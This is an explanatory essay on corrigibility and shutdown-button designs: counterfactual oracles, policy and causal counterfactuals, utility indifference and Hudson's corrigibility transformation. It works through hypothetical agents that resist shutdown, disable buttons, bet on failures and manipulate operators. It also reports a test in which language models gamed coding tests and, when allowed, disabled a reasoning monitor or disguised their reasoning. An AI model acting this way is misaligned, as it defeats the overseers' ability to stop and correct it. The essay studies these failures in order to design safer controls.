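The backup is rewarded only if both answers are erased, so it predicts 6. The main oracle is rewarded only if its own answer is erased. In 99% of those cases, people read the backup's prediction and the company earns 7.8. In the rest, nobody reads either answer and the company earns 6. The main oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. This correctly predicts earnings when nobody reads the main oracle's answer, but people wanted to know the earnings when nobody reads any answer, which are 6. With a second backup, the main oracle would predict almost 8.9, and with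 infinitely many backups, it would predict the self-confirming value of 10.5.

This can also happen by accident. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups each building a counterfactual oracle to predict the same market. When one group erases an answer, the other groups still publish theirs, so the oracles learn from each other's effects on the market. The groups could prevent this by using the same random source, so that all their erasures happen together, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate.

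### Erasures that happen only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an oracle that shows people every answer it produces. A learning system observes the real world and models how the world responds to what appears on the oracle's screen. The oracle then plans in an altered version of this model, where people see a blank screen whatever it answers. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens in the altered version and displays that answer to real people.

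This is in effect a policy counterfactual with "show a blank screen" as the default policy. People can read every answer, so the hospital never has to treat a patient without a prediction. They also don't have to arrange a real test and a secure scorer for each erased answer, because the oracle compares its possible answers inside the model.

The drawback is that the model has to predict how people respond to a blank screen when they have never seen one. In the company example, a learning system could work out from enough public predictions and profits that profit is 0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × prediction. If it then treated a blank screen as a prediction of zero, it would expect the company to earn 4.2, when the true figure is 6. The mistake would not show up in its records, because they include no blank screens.

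Holtman recognizes the difficulty and describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a form of exploration that solves it. Another solution is to learn from occasions when people asked about something else. A day when the oracle predicts only one company's profit is evidence of how the other 25 do without a prediction, as long as investors don't move money between the companies. Holtman's oracle also has the backup problem if the people in the model respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

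*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that makes predictions without having goals, and suggests asking it for probabilities on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. It warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. Sometimes actually deleting the output would avoid this problem because the data would then include cases where nobody read the answer.

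A later paper on the same project, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach. Its predictor is meant to work out what would happen if people read a given answer, but training never rewards it for the effects of its own answers. When people reading any of several answers would make that answer true, a separate program chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit.

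## Whether people's actual choices steer the agent

People can decide for themselves what to do with an oracle's answer, but an agent that acts on its own needs some way for people to redirect it. A causal counterfactual makes the agent follow the choices people actually make, whereas a policy counterfactual makes it follow the choices they would have made under the default policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward conditional on an event X if the agent gets exactly R1 in every complete history where X certainly happened, and exactly R0 in every one where it certainly didn't. The original compound reward meets this definition. The policy counterfactual's reward is conditional on Y, the default-policy version of X, and usually not on X itself. A table in the February 2018 version of the paper compares the methods on this point, listing "counterfactually only" for the policy counterfactual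 and "yes" for the causal counterfactual.

Strictly, the causal counterfactual fails the test too. If a customer has a band, the robot gets R1 multiplied by the probability of Y1, which can be as low as 1/298. But the robot can't change this probability, so it makes the same choices as it would if it received all of R1. So the "yes" is true of the agent's behaviour, which is what matters to a person with a button.

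### Two customers on whom the robots disagree

The two repaired wristband robots behave identically until one of them makes a mistake. Suppose a robot, perhaps because of a fault, gives bands to 300 customers who look underage, 100 of whom are of age. Humans check 2 of the 200 underage customers and take their bands away, which leaves 298 customers with bands.

The opposite mistake is to withhold bands from customers who look old enough. Those who still have no band at the bar are of age with probability 198/298, as before.

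Armstrong and O'Rourke don't discuss these histories, but we can calculate from their model what each robot does about the drink:

| Customer | Probability of being of age | Value of serving, policy counterfactual | Value of serving, causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks underage, has kept a band | 100/298 | −98/298, so refuse | 1/298, so serve |
| Looks old enough, has no band | 198/298 | 98/298, so serve | −1/298, so refuse |

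If the aim is to serve adults and nobody else, the policy counterfactual robot makes the right decision for 198 of the 298 customers in each row, and the causal counterfactual robot does so for only 100. The causal counterfactual robot is always right, and the policy counterfactual robot always wrong, if the aim is for the bands to determine who drinks.

The causal counterfactual robot does badly by the standard of age because these bands contain hardly any human judgement. They mostly reflect the robot's own mistake, since humans check only 1 customer in 100. If humans instead check a fraction c of customers, somebody who looks underage and has kept a band is of age with probability:

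100 / (100 + 200 × (1 − c))

If c is more than one half, so are this probability and the probability that somebody who looks old enough but has no band is underage. So if humans check more than half of all customers, both robots use the band to decide whom to serve, even after a mistake. They disagree only when the band is poor evidence of what would have happened under the default policy.

### Mistakes that people notice only by watching

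In the concert example, the robot with the policy counterfactual can still rely on a sensible fact, the customer's age. A stop button is different because people often press it in response to what the agent has just done.

Suppose a robot's default policy is to do nothing. One operator in 100 is so nervous that they would press the stop button even if the robot stood idle, and the rest would press it only if the robot did some damage. The robot starts to flood the workshop, and its operator presses the button. Both kinds of operator would do this, so the press doesn't help the robot tell which kind it has, and the probability of Y, that the operator would press the button under the default policy, stays at 1/100. If the robot can earn 100 from its task when Y is false, or 1 from shutting down when Y is true, it expects 99 from carrying on and 0.01 from stopping, so it carries on.

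The designers can't fix this by raising the shutdown reward. The reward would have to be more than 9,900 to outweigh the task, but then the robot would shut down without waiting for the press, because the probability of Y was already 1/100. With Taylor's three-sided die, the press would make Y0 impossible, and the robot would shut down.

A more active default policy helps a little. If the default is a simple, well-tested way of doing the same task, the robot obeys any button press that the default would have provoked. But it still ignores people who object to something only the real robot does, and people are most likely to need the button when the robot does something new.

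Hudson gives three reasons why people might want to change an AI agent's goal:

- The designers specified the wrong goal, as when training for user approval made language models too sycophantic.
- They specified the right goal, but the agent learned a different one.
- People now want something else, perhaps because of what the AI has told them.

People often discover a badly specified or badly learned goal by watching the agent pursue it. If the default policy never pursues that goal, the people in the hypothetical case never find out that anything is wrong.

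A hypothetical choice can also become outdated, even if X is a decision people make on the last day, because the agent's actions change the real world but not the hypothetical one. Suppose an agent can either make a vaccine or build houses, people review the choice every January, and the default policy is to do nothing. The agent makes so much vaccine that the disease disappears. Under the default policy the disease would still be spreading and people would ask for more vaccine, so the agent keeps making it. Rewarding it for lives saved instead of doses produced would remove its reason to make more vaccine, but it still wouldn't build houses.

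### What can go wrong with actual choices

The main argument for hypothetical choices is that nobody can tamper with them. *Reward function learning: the value function* compares an ideal learning process to looking up what is right on a read-only list, and compares asking the programmer to looking it up on a list that the agent can also write on. It warns that a read-only list can easily become writable in practice as the agent grows more powerful. But the agent cannot change what people would have done under a default policy, however powerful it becomes.

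*Optimisation in manipulating humans: engineered fanatics vs yes-men* points out that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any set of values, so an AI whose task is to satisfy human preferences might change the preferences to suit itself. The post suggests that a counterfactual definition of preferences could prevent this, but says it isn't clear how to write one. As an alternative, it considers how hard an AI would have to work to turn a person into a maximizer of a particular goal.

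The causal counterfactual gives the agent no reason to manipulate people's choice to increase its reward, but it doesn't protect the choice from other influences. Suppose the agent's ordinary task is to write popular news articles. It gains nothing by making its readers more or less willing to press the button, but the most popular articles may have that effect anyway, and the agent will accept the result.

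An agent with a causal counterfactual will also obey an intruder who gets to the button. Hudson raises this concern about corrigible agents generally, since somebody could use the update channel to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests. Designers therefore have to decide who may send updates and which ones. With a policy counterfactual, an intruder's press would be at most weak evidence of what the operators would have decided.

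Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, suggests that for people to control a system, their instructions presumably have to affect what it does. A causal counterfactual meets this standard. A policy counterfactual meets it only while the agent is unsure what people would have chosen, because their instructions matter only as evidence of that choice. Once the agent is sure, their instructions do not affect its reward. But control in this sense provides only obedience, one of the three parts of being shutdown instructable.

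A more basic worry is that people can't have this sort of control without making the reward riggable. Armstrong and colleagues share this worry and suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

The die provides one way around the difficulty. We can treat the button as a learning process with three candidate reward functions. R1 and R0 each have a probability of 1/1,000, and a reward function that always gives zero has a probability of 998/1,000. The die alone determines which one is correct, so the process is uninfluenceable. People can still steer the agent while it runs, because a press rules out R0. The drawback is that the agent gives no weight to 998 cases in 1,000.

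### Whether the answer exists before anyone asks

A policy counterfactual works best if people already have a view that almost any reasonable default policy would bring out. Two commenters under Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable agents* extended this argument and disagreed about whether people construct their values or already have them.

The commenter who thought that people construct their values distinguished narrow values from ambitious ones. Narrow values concern things like having a nice time now or being in control of one's AI systems, and many of them probably exist in advance. Ambitious values concern how the universe should be in the long run. On this view, a person's brain processes produce behaviour now and could produce coherent ambitious values after long reflection, so those values can't cause the person's present behaviour. This is a problem for standard methods such as inverse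 reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they behave.

The other commenter objected that if values appeared only at the end of a long reflection, nobody would have a reason to care how it turned out, because anyone who cared would already have the relevant values. The reply was that caring about the reflection is itself a narrow value.

The most useful remark for choosing between the two constructions is in a reply that appears to be Armstrong's. According to the reply, narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while the result of ambitious learning depends heavily on the details of the counterfactual. Under almost any default policy, people would want a robot to stop flooding their workshop. But their answers about the design of cities in a hundred years might depend on which questions they were asked under the default policy, and in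 what order.

Relying on people's actual choices doesn't avoid the problem, because people would form their views while dealing with the real agent. But they can at least see the results and change their minds.

The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of values also made an argument that applies to both constructions. An AI could plausibly learn ambitious values only through some process of reflection that people trust. If they had one, they could use it to decide what the AI should do, which seems about as easy as using it to decide what is valuable. But this argument overlooks how often an agent may act. A slow, laborious process could choose between two reward functions once a year, but it couldn't choose every action for an agent that acts many times a day.

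### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Both of Armstrong's constructions require designers to know in advance which rewards people might choose between. Hudson's corrigibility transformation lets people replace the agent's goal with any other goal.

The transformation starts with the agent's original goal and changes it in four steps:

1. The agent gets a reward for each action as soon as it chooses the action. This reward is the total it could expect under the original goal from that action and everything after it. The agent then picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards.
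2. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that people send through an approved channel. Refusing costs nothing, so the agent has no reason to pay for another way to block updates.
3. The agent gets the reward for refusing whether or not it refuses. It therefore no longer minds accepting.
4. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting, which breaks the tie.

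Hudson's main example is a robot that has to cross a grid to a target. On the way, it passes a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables these requests. To see how the transformation works, suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, because it may then never arrive. Going to the button first takes longer and is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

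| Route | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Button first | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Button first | Accept | 9 | 9.1 |

With the original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it goes to the button first, because 9 is more than 5. If they give it a large reward for each shutdown it accepts, it tries to trigger shutdown requests. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and shuts down when asked.

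Hudson proves that, until the first request for an update, the transformed agent achieves its original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof requires that the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has, and that the world responds to an action the same way whatever the agent's goal. An extension to agents that build other agents penalizes any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal, but designers would first have to identify those actions.

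The transformed agent may still block updates by accident. If pressing the button did not lower the robot's reward, the two routes would tie, so Hudson advises designers to make tampering with the channel lower the reward at least slightly. If the button also opened a shortcut that raised the value of that route to 11, the robot would press it to take the shortcut, and people would lose their means of stopping it. An agent with the die could do the same. Hudson also warns that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

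The agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused, which it never observes if it always accepts. To address this, Hudson proposes making the "accept" action sometimes fail during training. People then occasionally lose control at random, as they do with the die, but only while the agent is learning.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the method on two grids and on language models. The first grid is a version of the shutdown example in which one kind of tile triggers shutdown through an approved channel and another through an unapproved one. A separate button disables each channel. The robot should disable the unapproved channel and leave the approved one alone. It usually did so with the transformation, but almost never with ordinary training, with small or large rewards for updates, or with a built-in rule that it must accept updates.

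On the second grid, the agent earns rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The agent should pick fruit as if there were no updates and accept any update it receives. The transformation came closest to this, but large rewards for updates did about as well. The main difference was that agents with those rewards often skipped ripe fruit next to them to reach supervised fruit and get the update.

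For the third test, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could submit any code if it detected an intention to cheat. The averages for the three models were:

| | Goal is to pass the tests | Same goal, told they can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
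|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the task | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before. The theory predicts this because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction but not the rest of its goal. The monitor caught almost all the cheating in every case.

Tampering fell sharply, from 73.4% to 1.0%, but Hudson only described the transformed goal in the prompt and did not train the models on it. The models may have left the monitor alone because the prompt made it clear that they should. None of the three set-ups simply asked them not to touch it, so we can't tell how much of the fall a plain request would have produced. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training as the next step.

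### What would settle the question

Whether to use people's hypothetical or actual decisions depends partly on facts that researchers could measure. They could ask what people would decide under each of several default policies that seem reasonable. If the answers agree, the hypothetical decision is a stable fact about those people. If the answers differ, the decision depends on the default, so an agent with a policy counterfactual is in effect following whoever picked that default.

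Researchers could also collect cases where people's actual decision differs from the hypothetical one, and have well-informed reviewers judge which was better. If people were mostly reacting to real faults in the agent's work, that would favour the causal counterfactual or Hudson's method. If the agent or somebody else had mostly misled them, that would favour the policy counterfactual. At the concert, reviewers could settle each case by checking the customer's ID. For decisions about the long-term future, reviewers would have no equivalent of an ID to check, and the agent may have influenced them too.

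The answer may well differ from one decision to another, and designers can use both constructions in the same agent. In the shutdown example, R0 can be any reward for ordinary work that is independent of the die, so it can be a policy counterfactual reward. The agent would then choose between two long-term goals by what people would have said under the default policy, and would still stop when somebody pressed the button.

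## Whether the agent must act on distorted probabilities

An agent whose reward depends on the die still obeys a button press, but it earns nothing in 998 cases out of 1,000, so it plans as if those cases could not happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke also use this effect deliberately and call it "effective disbelief". Designers may want an agent to behave as if some event Z will never happen, without giving it a false model of the world. Theorem 13 in their paper shows that it is enough to give the agent a constant reward c whenever Z happens:

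R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R

If Z is unriggable, an agent with this reward behaves exactly as if it had the reward R and believed Z to be impossible. To see why, split the expected reward of a policy π after a history h into two parts:

c × I_Z(h) + (1 − I_Z(h)) × (expected R under π, given h and not-Z)

Since Z is unriggable, I_Z(h) is the same for every policy. The agent can change only the last factor, the reward it would expect if it had ruled Z out.

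Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin. If an agent's gains and losses don't count when the coin lands heads, it will bet any amount on tails at any odds. Its bets on anything that is evidence about the coin are distorted too. Suppose a witness who is right nine times out of ten has seen the coin and is about to announce the result. The agent bets as if the witness had a 90% chance of announcing "tails", when the true chance is 50%.

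A commenter under *Utility vs probability: idea synthesis* wrote that doubling the probability of every world where an event happens is equivalent to seeing evidence for the event, and so is the corresponding change to the utility function. An observer who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell a false belief from a reweighted reward.

The wristband robot shows how acting on distorted probabilities can lower an agent's reward. In Proposition 14, Armstrong and O'Rourke count both of the robot's rewards only when a human checks the customer. The robot then acts as if humans check everybody, and it still gives bands and drinks only to people it believes to be of age. But it would ask for ID whenever the penalty for asking was below 1/3, compared with 1/300 for the causal counterfactual robot. If the penalty were 0.1, it would ask every customer, to avoid corrections that actually lower its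 reward by 1/300 per customer.

The causal counterfactual is another case of Theorem 13, where Z is the event that neither Y1 nor Y0 happens and c is zero. The agent knows the true probabilities, but it acts as if the die always either presses or blocks the button, with a probability of one half for each.

### Winning the lottery by pressing the button

Theorem 13 requires an event that the agent can't rig. Soares and colleagues analysed a reward that makes an agent disregard the button press itself, which it can rig. If the button stays up, the agent gets R0. If somebody presses it, the agent gets R1 plus a payment that depends on its first action a:

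f(a) = E[R0 | not-X, a] − E[R1 | X, a]

Here E[R0 | not-X, a] is the expected value of R0 given that the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. The total expected reward is then:

P(not-X | a) × E[R0 | not-X, a] + P(X | a) × (E[R1 | X, a] + f(a)) = E[R0 | not-X, a]

The probability of a press no longer appears in the agent's objective, as the designers intended. But the agent now maximizes its ordinary reward assuming that nobody presses the button, and it can influence what else is true when nobody presses it.

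Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's authors, illustrated the problem with a lottery. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10. It could instead spend all its resources on a ticket with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of paying 1,000, and build a device that presses the button if the ticket loses. The ticket's expected value is 0.001. But the button stays up only if the ticket wins, so E[R0 | not-X, a] is 1,000, and the agent buys the ticket. The agent almost certainly loses and shuts down, but a compensating reward makes up for this. If shutting down is worth 1, the compensating reward is 999, so the agent gets the same 1,000 as if it had won.

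Soares and colleagues give a simpler example with a coin. The agent gets 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises the expected value to 10. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

The same reasoning is more dangerous when it involves people instead of arms. If the agent expects its programmers to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change their minds. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever it is unlucky, so that somebody else will press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world.

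Fixing the weights of the two rewards allows the same trick. Arbital's entry describes an agent that gives R0 a weight of 0.75 and R1 a weight of 0.25, whatever the true chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

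The entry also considers requiring the weight on R1 to match the true chance of a press, given what the agent does, but then there may be no stable answer. Suppose an impact is equally bad under both rewards, and the agent starts with a weight of 10% on R1. It plans to press the button if the asteroid hits, which makes the true chance of a press 99%. With a weight of 99%, it does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the true chance 1% and leads it back to the first plan. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor actually proposed using an intervention on the button, as the die does.

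The lottery trick violates the first of the four conditions on a causal counterfactual, because the agent can rig whether the button stays up.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, which moves an agent from one goal to another, avoids the trick in a different way. The reward depends on the agent's circumstances at the time of the change. An agent with a losing ticket gets nothing, because its old goal would have been worth nothing with that ticket. But until the change, the agent plans as if it will keep its old goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn in the February 2018 version that it would be willing to delete itself and hand over to a subagent that would permanently keep the old goal. Designers can discourage this by letting the agent keep a small share of the new goal's value, but it may then pursue the old goal less well before the change.

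### Bets that the die makes attractive

With the die, the device no longer helps. R0 counts only in Y0, where the mechanism holds the button up whether the ticket wins or loses, so the ticket has its true chance of winning. The agent expects (10 + 1)/1,000 from doing its task and (0.001 + 1)/1,000 from buying the ticket, so it does its task.

An unriggable die is not enough for this, because Y0 must also be independent of R0 (the third condition). Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and the agent can rewire the mechanism so that it blocks the button exactly when the ticket wins. The chance of a block is still 1 in 1,000, so Y0 is still unriggable. But the ticket has now won in every case where R0 counts, so Y0 is no longer independent of R0.

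An agent that can't influence the die can still bet on it. Fallenstein imagined an agent offering a deal to a businessperson. Adapted to the die, the deal is that an agent with 100 units of money pays all of it if the die does nothing, and receives 1,000 if the die presses or blocks the button. The businessperson expects to gain 0.998 × 100 − 0.002 × 1,000, or 97.8. The agent is also glad to make the deal, even though it loses everything 998 times out of 1,000, because it ends up with 1,100 in the only cases where it gets any reward.

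This bet also violates the independence condition, because the agent's money, and so its reward, depends on the die. Settling the bet would violate the fourth condition too, because an agent that has to pay learns that neither rare event happened. The formal definition rules the bet out, but designers would have to enforce that rule on an agent that is looking for someone to bet with.

Taylor's version of the problem doesn't require anyone to see the die. The agent acts as if the position of the button had nothing to do with what people want. Suppose an operator has announced that they will push the button. The chance that it goes down is 999 in 1,000, but the agent acts as if it were one half, because the die presses the button in half of the cases it cares about and blocks it in the other half. A neighbour offers to pay the agent 2 if the button stays up, in return for 1 if it goes down.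 If money is worth the same under both rewards, this is how the bet looks:

- By the agent's weights: 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5
- By the true probabilities: 0.001 × 2 − 0.999 × 1 = −0.997

This bet violates the independence condition if independence must hold from the first turn, but so does almost any useful agent, because what the agent achieves depends on whether it sees the button down. The proof that the agent follows the button needs independence only once the button has settled. By then the agent has already won or lost the bet, so if we require independence only from that point, the bet violates none of the conditions.

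In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong argues that ignoring a likely event makes little difference to an agent's other estimates, "except for bets that turn on" that event. But an agent can make such a bet without a partner. If it devotes half its preparations to a button failure that happens 1 time in 1,000, it is in effect betting on that failure. This violates none of the conditions on the weaker reading.

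### What people do when the button fails

Taylor's second problem is more dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. If somebody pushes a shutdown button and the button doesn't go down, they will probably try something else, such as cutting the power or, in Taylor's example, using bombs. The button almost never fails this way, but the agent gives a great deal of weight to the cases where it does.

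Suppose the ordinary task is worth 100, and the operator is equally likely to push the button or not. If the operator pushes and the button fails, people attack the agent, and it achieves only 20. In the cases where R0 counts, the agent expects 60. It would give up as much as 40 to prevent the attack, although a failed push happens in only 1 run out of 2,000. By the true probabilities, preventing the attack is worth 80/2,000, or 0.04.

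The agent could prevent the attack by persuading people in advance to trust it if the button fails, or by persuading the operator not to push the button. The die was meant to remove any incentive to influence the operator's decision, but the incentive returns once people react to a failed button. In the opposite case, where the button goes down when nobody has touched it, people may try to restart the agent, so it may have a reason to prepare for that too.

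In this case the agent violates the independence condition without making any bets. When the button stays up, usually nobody has pushed it, and the agent can work without interference. In Y0, half the operators have pushed it and are about to attack, so R0 is lower than it usually is with the button up. To restore independence, people would have to behave the same way whether they had left the button alone or pushed it and it had failed. Taylor considered telling them not to use bombs after a failure, but thought this was brittle and unrealistic.

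Christiano made the same point in the comments on Armstrong's post on counterfactuals. If a button for setting off explosives works 99.9999% of the time, people who see it fail will probably panic and turn off the machine anyway. An agent that plans for this case therefore depends on a reaction nobody has observed.

Christiano's warning about strange hypotheses also matters more when the event is rarer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that its situation is staged in a way that guarantees Y0. If the die blocks the button 1 time in a trillion, then in the cases the agent cares about, the staged world is 1,000 times more likely than an ordinary block. If the die blocks the button 1 time in 1,000, the staged world is a million times less likely than an ordinary block. Making the agent extremely confident in its model would remove such hypotheses, but Christiano expected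 this to cause other strange behaviour.

Making the rare events more frequent also reduces the distortion. If the die blocked the button a quarter of the time and pressed it a quarter of the time, the agent would act as if each had a probability of one half, which is only twice the true probability. But a quarter of all pushes would then fail. Christiano preferred reasonably likely events for these designs, which works better for an oracle than for an emergency stop button.

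### True probabilities and odd prices

An agent with a policy counterfactual does not disregard any cases, because the weights on its two rewards always add up to 1. As in the envelope example, it gains nothing by making the actual choice depend on a lottery. It would also turn down the bets on the die and the button, as long as money is worth the same under both rewards.

If money is worth more under one reward, the agent will trade at prices that look as if it had false beliefs. Let p be the probability of Y, and let a unit of money be worth v1 under R1 and v0 under R0. Suppose a contract pays the agent g if Y is false and costs it l if Y is true. Signing changes its expected reward by:

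(1 − p) × v0 × g − p × v1 × l

The agent therefore signs if g/l is greater than (p × v1)/((1 − p) × v0). An agent that just wanted as much money as possible would compare g/l with p/(1 − p). In trades between Y and not-Y, the policy counterfactual agent behaves like this second agent with a different probability for Y:

p × v1 / (p × v1 + (1 − p) × v0)

Suppose Y has a probability of one half, and money is worth ten times as much under R0. The agent then trades as if Y had a probability of 1/11. It will agree to pay 9 units of money if Y is true in return for 1 unit if Y is false. This trade loses 4 units on average but raises the agent's expected reward by 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 9 = 0.5.

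Fair prices don't solve the problem. If the agent has 100 units of money, it expects a reward of 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 1,000, or 550. If it instead bets all its money on not-Y at even odds, it will have 200 units if Y is false and none if Y is true, for an expected reward of 1,000. If Y turns out to be true, people would have chosen R1 under the default policy, but the agent has no money left to pursue R1. This can happen even though no outsider cheated the agent and the bet was the right decision by its own reward.

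Such a trade needs something that both sides can check, like the customer's age in the wristband robot's case. When Y is a hypothetical decision, nobody can check it directly, but the agent could bet on something correlated with it, such as an opinion poll.

Designers can reduce the problem of unequal rewards by multiplying R1 by ten, so that money is worth the same under both rewards. This works only if they know the exchange rate and it stays constant. Diminishing returns also help, because the agent stops trading once another unit of money is worth the same under both rewards. The causal counterfactual agent has this problem too, and it also acts on distorted probabilities for the die, whereas the policy counterfactual agent still uses the true probability for anything unrelated to Y.

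### Shifting the weights back

Armstrong proposed a repair that keeps the agent's bets accurate and changes how strongly a press determines its goal. *Translation “counterfactual”* explains it with a button that people are equally likely to press or leave alone, until the agent does something that raises the chance of a press to 3/4. To cancel this change, the agent sometimes has to keep pursuing R0 after a press:

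| Outcome | Before the action | After it, uncorrected | After it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed, agent pursues R1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Pressed, agent pursues R0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Not pressed, agent pursues R0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The agent still expects a press 3 times out of 4, which is correct. But R1 has a total weight of one half, as before, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

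*The best value indifference method (so far)* gives the general rule. After each action, the agent compares the expected weight on each reward with its weight before the action, and subtracts any change from every possible later weight. Suppose R1 has a weight of 0.5, and an action would leave it at 0.7 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected weight has risen by 0.1, so the rule lowers 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.4. The agent can still learn from what it sees because the gap between the two weights remains.

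If this shift would take a weight below 0 or above 1, the rule uses the closest set of allowed weights with the right average. In the button example, an equal shift would give R1 a weight of 3/4 after a press and −1/4 without one. The closest allowed weights are 2/3 and 0, which match the table. Armstrong also considered allowing negative weights, which would have the same fault as the algebraic correction described earlier.

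The lottery ticket loses most of its appeal. In the earlier example with goals u and v, the AI has a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning, and it can arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. With fixed weights, this raised its expected score from 0.325 to 0.75. With the repair, u has its full weight when the ticket wins. When the ticket loses, u must have a weight of 4/9 to bring its average back to one half. The AI then scores 0 on u and 0.5 on v, so its expected score is:

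0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.5 = 0.35

The AI no longer acts as if it were likely to win, but it still gains 0.025 by giving v more weight when v is the easier goal. It can do this because the repair makes the weights unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Armstrong notes that extending the repair to make the weights uninfluenceable turns it into the policy counterfactual.

The drawback of the repair is that the agent can depart from what people have told it to do. After the press in the table, R1 has a weight of 2/3 and R0 has a weight of 1/3. If shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 100, the agent carries on. The result is even worse for the operator who pressed the button because the robot was flooding the workshop. A press had a 1 in 100 chance before the flood and is certain afterwards, so R1 keeps a weight of 1/100 and the robot ignores the button, just as it did with a policy counterfactual.

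Armstrong acknowledges that this drift can accumulate but offers two reassurances. First, an agent usually gets more reward if people agree with its goal, so it has some reason not to push them away from it. Second, if it later manipulates people back into agreement, on average this only undoes its earlier influence. Neither reassurance would help the operator of the flooded workshop, because the robot would now have a reason to talk the operator out of objecting. For readers who found this unsatisfactory, Armstrong promised a version that penalizes the agent for shifting the weights.

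The method was also hard to apply. A commenter who tried to write a simple shutdown problem in Armstrong's framework couldn't work out what the starting weights should be. Armstrong answered that they could come from the chance of each command under a fixed policy, so this method needs a default policy too. He wasn't sure what would happen after several actions that each greatly changed the chance of a press.

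### What would settle the matter

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley that helps explain why these compromises keep appearing. The theorem concerns an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether anyone has manipulated the button. If such an agent prefers some prospect with the button up to some prospect with it down, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

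This result does not apply to an agent with the die, because manipulation changes how much that agent values the outcome. Suppose its task is worth 100 and an operator is equally likely to push the button or not. If the agent leaves the operator alone and the button stays up, the chance of Y0 is 1/500, so the task's expected value is 0.2. If the agent prevents the push, the chance of Y0 is 1/999 and the expected value falls to about 0.1. Armstrong's repair also adjusts for manipulation, by reducing the weight on R1 after a press that the agent has made more likely. It does not distort the agent's bets, so an agent can be indifferent to a press and still act on true probabilities.

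The repaired agent no longer obeys every button press. With the die, the agent obeys but no longer bets accurately. The corrective reward allows both obedience and accurate bets, but gives the agent no reason to protect its ability to change goals. Either a design without any of these faults or a proof that no such design exists would settle the theoretical question.

Newer proposals have similar problems. Thornley proposes comparing only histories of the same length, which Hudson criticizes for leading an agent to treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Under Hudson's own method, the agent chooses actions by what would happen if it refused updates, although it then accepts them. It would therefore take a bet that won it 1 if it was still running tomorrow and lost it 100 if it had shut down, even when it expected a shutdown command.

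Researchers could test how much the die's distortion matters in practice. They could train agents in a simulated workshop with other traders and with operators who react when the button fails, and vary how often the die blocks it. Measuring the agents' losses from bad bets and the effort they spend on influencing operators would show whether any blocking rate gives people reliable control with acceptable losses. Researchers could also run drills with real operators and a button that sometimes fails. Taylor's second problem would largely disappear if the operators acted as they would have without pushing the button. If they instead tried to unplug the agent, the independence condition would fail in exactly the cases the agent cares about.

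## How much the result depends on the model of the world

Knowing the true probability of everything it could ever observe may not be enough for an agent to work out the policy counterfactual, because models that assign the same probabilities to all these observations can imply different things about what would have happened under the default policy.

More data doesn't settle the disagreement. Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,000 patients, withhold it from 1,000 others, and find that half of each group survives. The drug may have no effect on anybody, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. A larger trial would look the same either way, because no patient can be in both groups. So we can't learn from the trial whether a patient who took the drug and survived would have survived without it. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

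A policy counterfactual raises the same kind of question about people's decisions. The operators experience only what the agent actually does, not what it would have done under the default policy.

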